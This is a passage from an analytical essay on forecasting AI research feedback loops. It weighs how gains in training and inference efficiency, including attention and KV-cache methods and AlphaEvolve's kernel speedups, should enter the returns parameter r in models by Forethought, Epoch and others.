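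If the past is a good guide, a company with a fixed stock of chips would improve its software about half as fast as the usual trend suggests. But Forethought points out that if each larger scale of compute makes new algorithms worth using, a company that stops adding compute at a very large scale may have many algorithms left to discover, and past progress would be a poor guide to how many.

In the Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho argues that earlier models of the loop make two errors that bias r in opposite directions. First, they assume progress of about threefold a year, which Ho now considers too low, and a higher figure would raise r several-fold. Second, they credit researchers with gains that came from scaling up a few existing ideas, which makes r too high. Ho has come to think a software explosion is less likely, but does not rule it out.

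Multi-query attention showed that savings from a smaller KV cache depend less on training scale. But part of the value of these savings came from longer contexts, which developers could train and serve because their compute was growing.

Hardware gains can also be mistaken for software progress. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that compares chips by their memory and communication with other chips as well as by FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, combined the index with chip sales. It found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The difference, a factor of about 1.8, came largely from newer chips that suit inference better. An analyst who saw tokens become cheaper and corrected only for growth in FLOP/s would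 credit that factor to software, even though it would disappear if the stock of chips were fixed.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, also forecast the number of AI workers from memory. They start with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, because its supply limits the production of AI chips. They estimate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. The choice of model therefore changes the size of the AI workforce by at least a factor of ten, a larger effect than almost any single attention technique has had in a complete service.

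### Counting one gain twice

The output of AI researchers on fixed hardware already includes some gains in training efficiency, so adding the full training gain to that output can count the same improvement twice. If a better method makes training four times as efficient, the developer can train an equally good model half the size and run twice as many copies, or train a better model of the same size, but can't do both in full.

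Measures based on price make it easy to count the same gain twice. Suppose training efficiency and running efficiency at a fixed score each rise threefold a year, close to the published estimates. Multiplying them gives a ninefold gain, or 3.2 doublings a year. But a threefold gain in training efficiency lets the developer make the model about 1.7 times smaller, which accounts for a factor of 1.7 in the running efficiency gain. Only the remaining factor of 1.7 is a separate gain, so the total is 5.2-fold, or 2.4 doublings a year.

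Even 2.4 may be too high. Forethought says a fourfold gain in training efficiency could improve running efficiency twofold to fourfold, because some methods help both equally. At the upper end, the training gain accounts for all of the running gain, leaving only 1.6 doublings. If research effort doubles every year, r is then 1.6, half of what simple addition gives.

Distillation adds another overlap, because part of the fall in price comes from whatever made the larger model better. Changes to the KV cache are easier to separate. Latent attention seems to help training slightly, but a forecaster can count that gain under training and the cheaper decoding under running cost.

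### AI systems that already speed up attention

AI has begun to improve this layer of software. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for new proposals. One of its tasks was to speed up a FlashAttention kernel running on GPUs. AlphaEvolve changed low-level code that a compiler had already optimised, making the kernel 32% faster and the steps before and after it 15% faster.

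AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications for training Gemini. This made the matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel took only about 5% of training time. Google DeepMind reported that work of this kind took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

These gains are real but small compared with the doublings that a self-sustaining feedback loop needs. If attention takes a fifth of a service's running time, a kernel that is 32% faster raises the whole service's output by about 5%. By Greenblatt's formula, that adds 3–4% to research labour.

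The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Kernel work suits automated search because a computer can measure a new version's speed and check that its output hasn't changed, without anyone judging the idea itself. This also explains why AI agents appeared early in this area, such as the kernel-writing agents in *CAKE*. But the requirement to keep the output unchanged also limits the benefit, since a kernel can only approach the speed of the chip. Redesigning the cache has more room for improvement, but checking each idea requires training runs, so automation probably helps less there for now.

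### Five ways to enter the gains

One equation covers most of the rules that forecasters use or could use. Let r_T be the number of doublings of training efficiency for each doubling of research effort, and let r_I be the same for methods that only cut running cost. Then

r = a × r_T + w × r_I

The weight a converts doublings of training efficiency into equivalent doublings of AI researchers, and w is the share of inference-only gains that counts. In the example below, research effort doubles in a year, training efficiency triples (r_T = 1.6), and inference-only methods halve running cost (r_I = 1). The last column halves r, which follows from the mixture equation if experiments make up half of research input and experiment compute previously grew as fast as the workforce.

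| Rule | a | w | r | r with experiment compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave inference-only gains out | 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Count running cost only | 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Weight by share of research compute (half of it generates text) | 1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Add both in full | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Convert everything into copies | 2 | 1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

For the same year of progress, r in the last column ranges from 0.8 to 2.1 depending on the rule, so the choice of rule alone can determine whether a forecast shows an acceleration.

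Ho's newsletter follows the first rule, which is sensible for studying training but leaves out the simplest way of adding AI researchers.

Eth and Davidson come close to counting both training and inference gains in full. They argue that the gains from quantisation and other methods that speed up a model's thinking multiply with those from better training algorithms, and that including these methods, along with fine-tuning and scaffolding, might as much as double r.

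Forethought's August 2025 model converts everything into parallel copies. The median r comes from a chain of adjustments:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Start with training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of copies, because models become more capable | 2.8 |
| Add fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
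| The scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The model has no separate step for inference-only gains. They could enter only through the third row, which Forethought says can include faster thinking. The final distribution runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and the model gives about a 60% chance that software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

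Forethought applies the running-cost rule in an appendix. It starts again from 1.4, lowers this to about 1 because training gains only partly carry over to running cost, then raises it to between 1 and 2 to include methods that cut running cost after training. These methods include more efficient caching for agents that re-read the same context, so attention research enters this estimate directly, though Forethought gives no separate figure for that research. The appendix also doesn't repeat the corrections for fixed experiments and fixed hardware, which lowered the main estimate from 4 to 1.7. Corrections in the same proportion would lower the range here to about 0.4–0.9, below the threshold.

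Other models avoid the question or handle it only partly. *AI 2027* relies mainly on estimates of how long human researchers would need to reach superhuman AI without AI help, so cheaper inference has little effect unless it changes the number or speed of automated researchers. Tadepalli's 2026 model treats the rate of efficiency progress as a separate input. Chan and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of efficiency in principle but have no separate data for them. None of these models weights inference gains by the share of research compute used to generate text.

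Keeping r_T and r_I separate is the most defensible choice, because they have different ceilings and respond differently to fixed compute. With a single number, readers also can't see that a source of progress too weak to sustain the loop alone can still push it over the threshold. If r_T is 0.4 and each training doubling is worth two doublings of copies, training contributes 0.8, and the loop fades if training is the only source of gains. Inference-only gains with an r_I of 0.5 would also fade alone, but together the two give 1.3. When inference-only methods reach their ceiling, r falls back to 0.8 and the acceleration ends.

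Forecasting with the equation requires knowing how much research effort has gone into each kind of progress, which AI companies don't publish. The estimates of 0.6 to 2.0 from KV-cache sizes can't simply stand in for r_I, because they cover only one part of running cost. If the rest of the inference software improved more slowly, the overall r_I would be lower.
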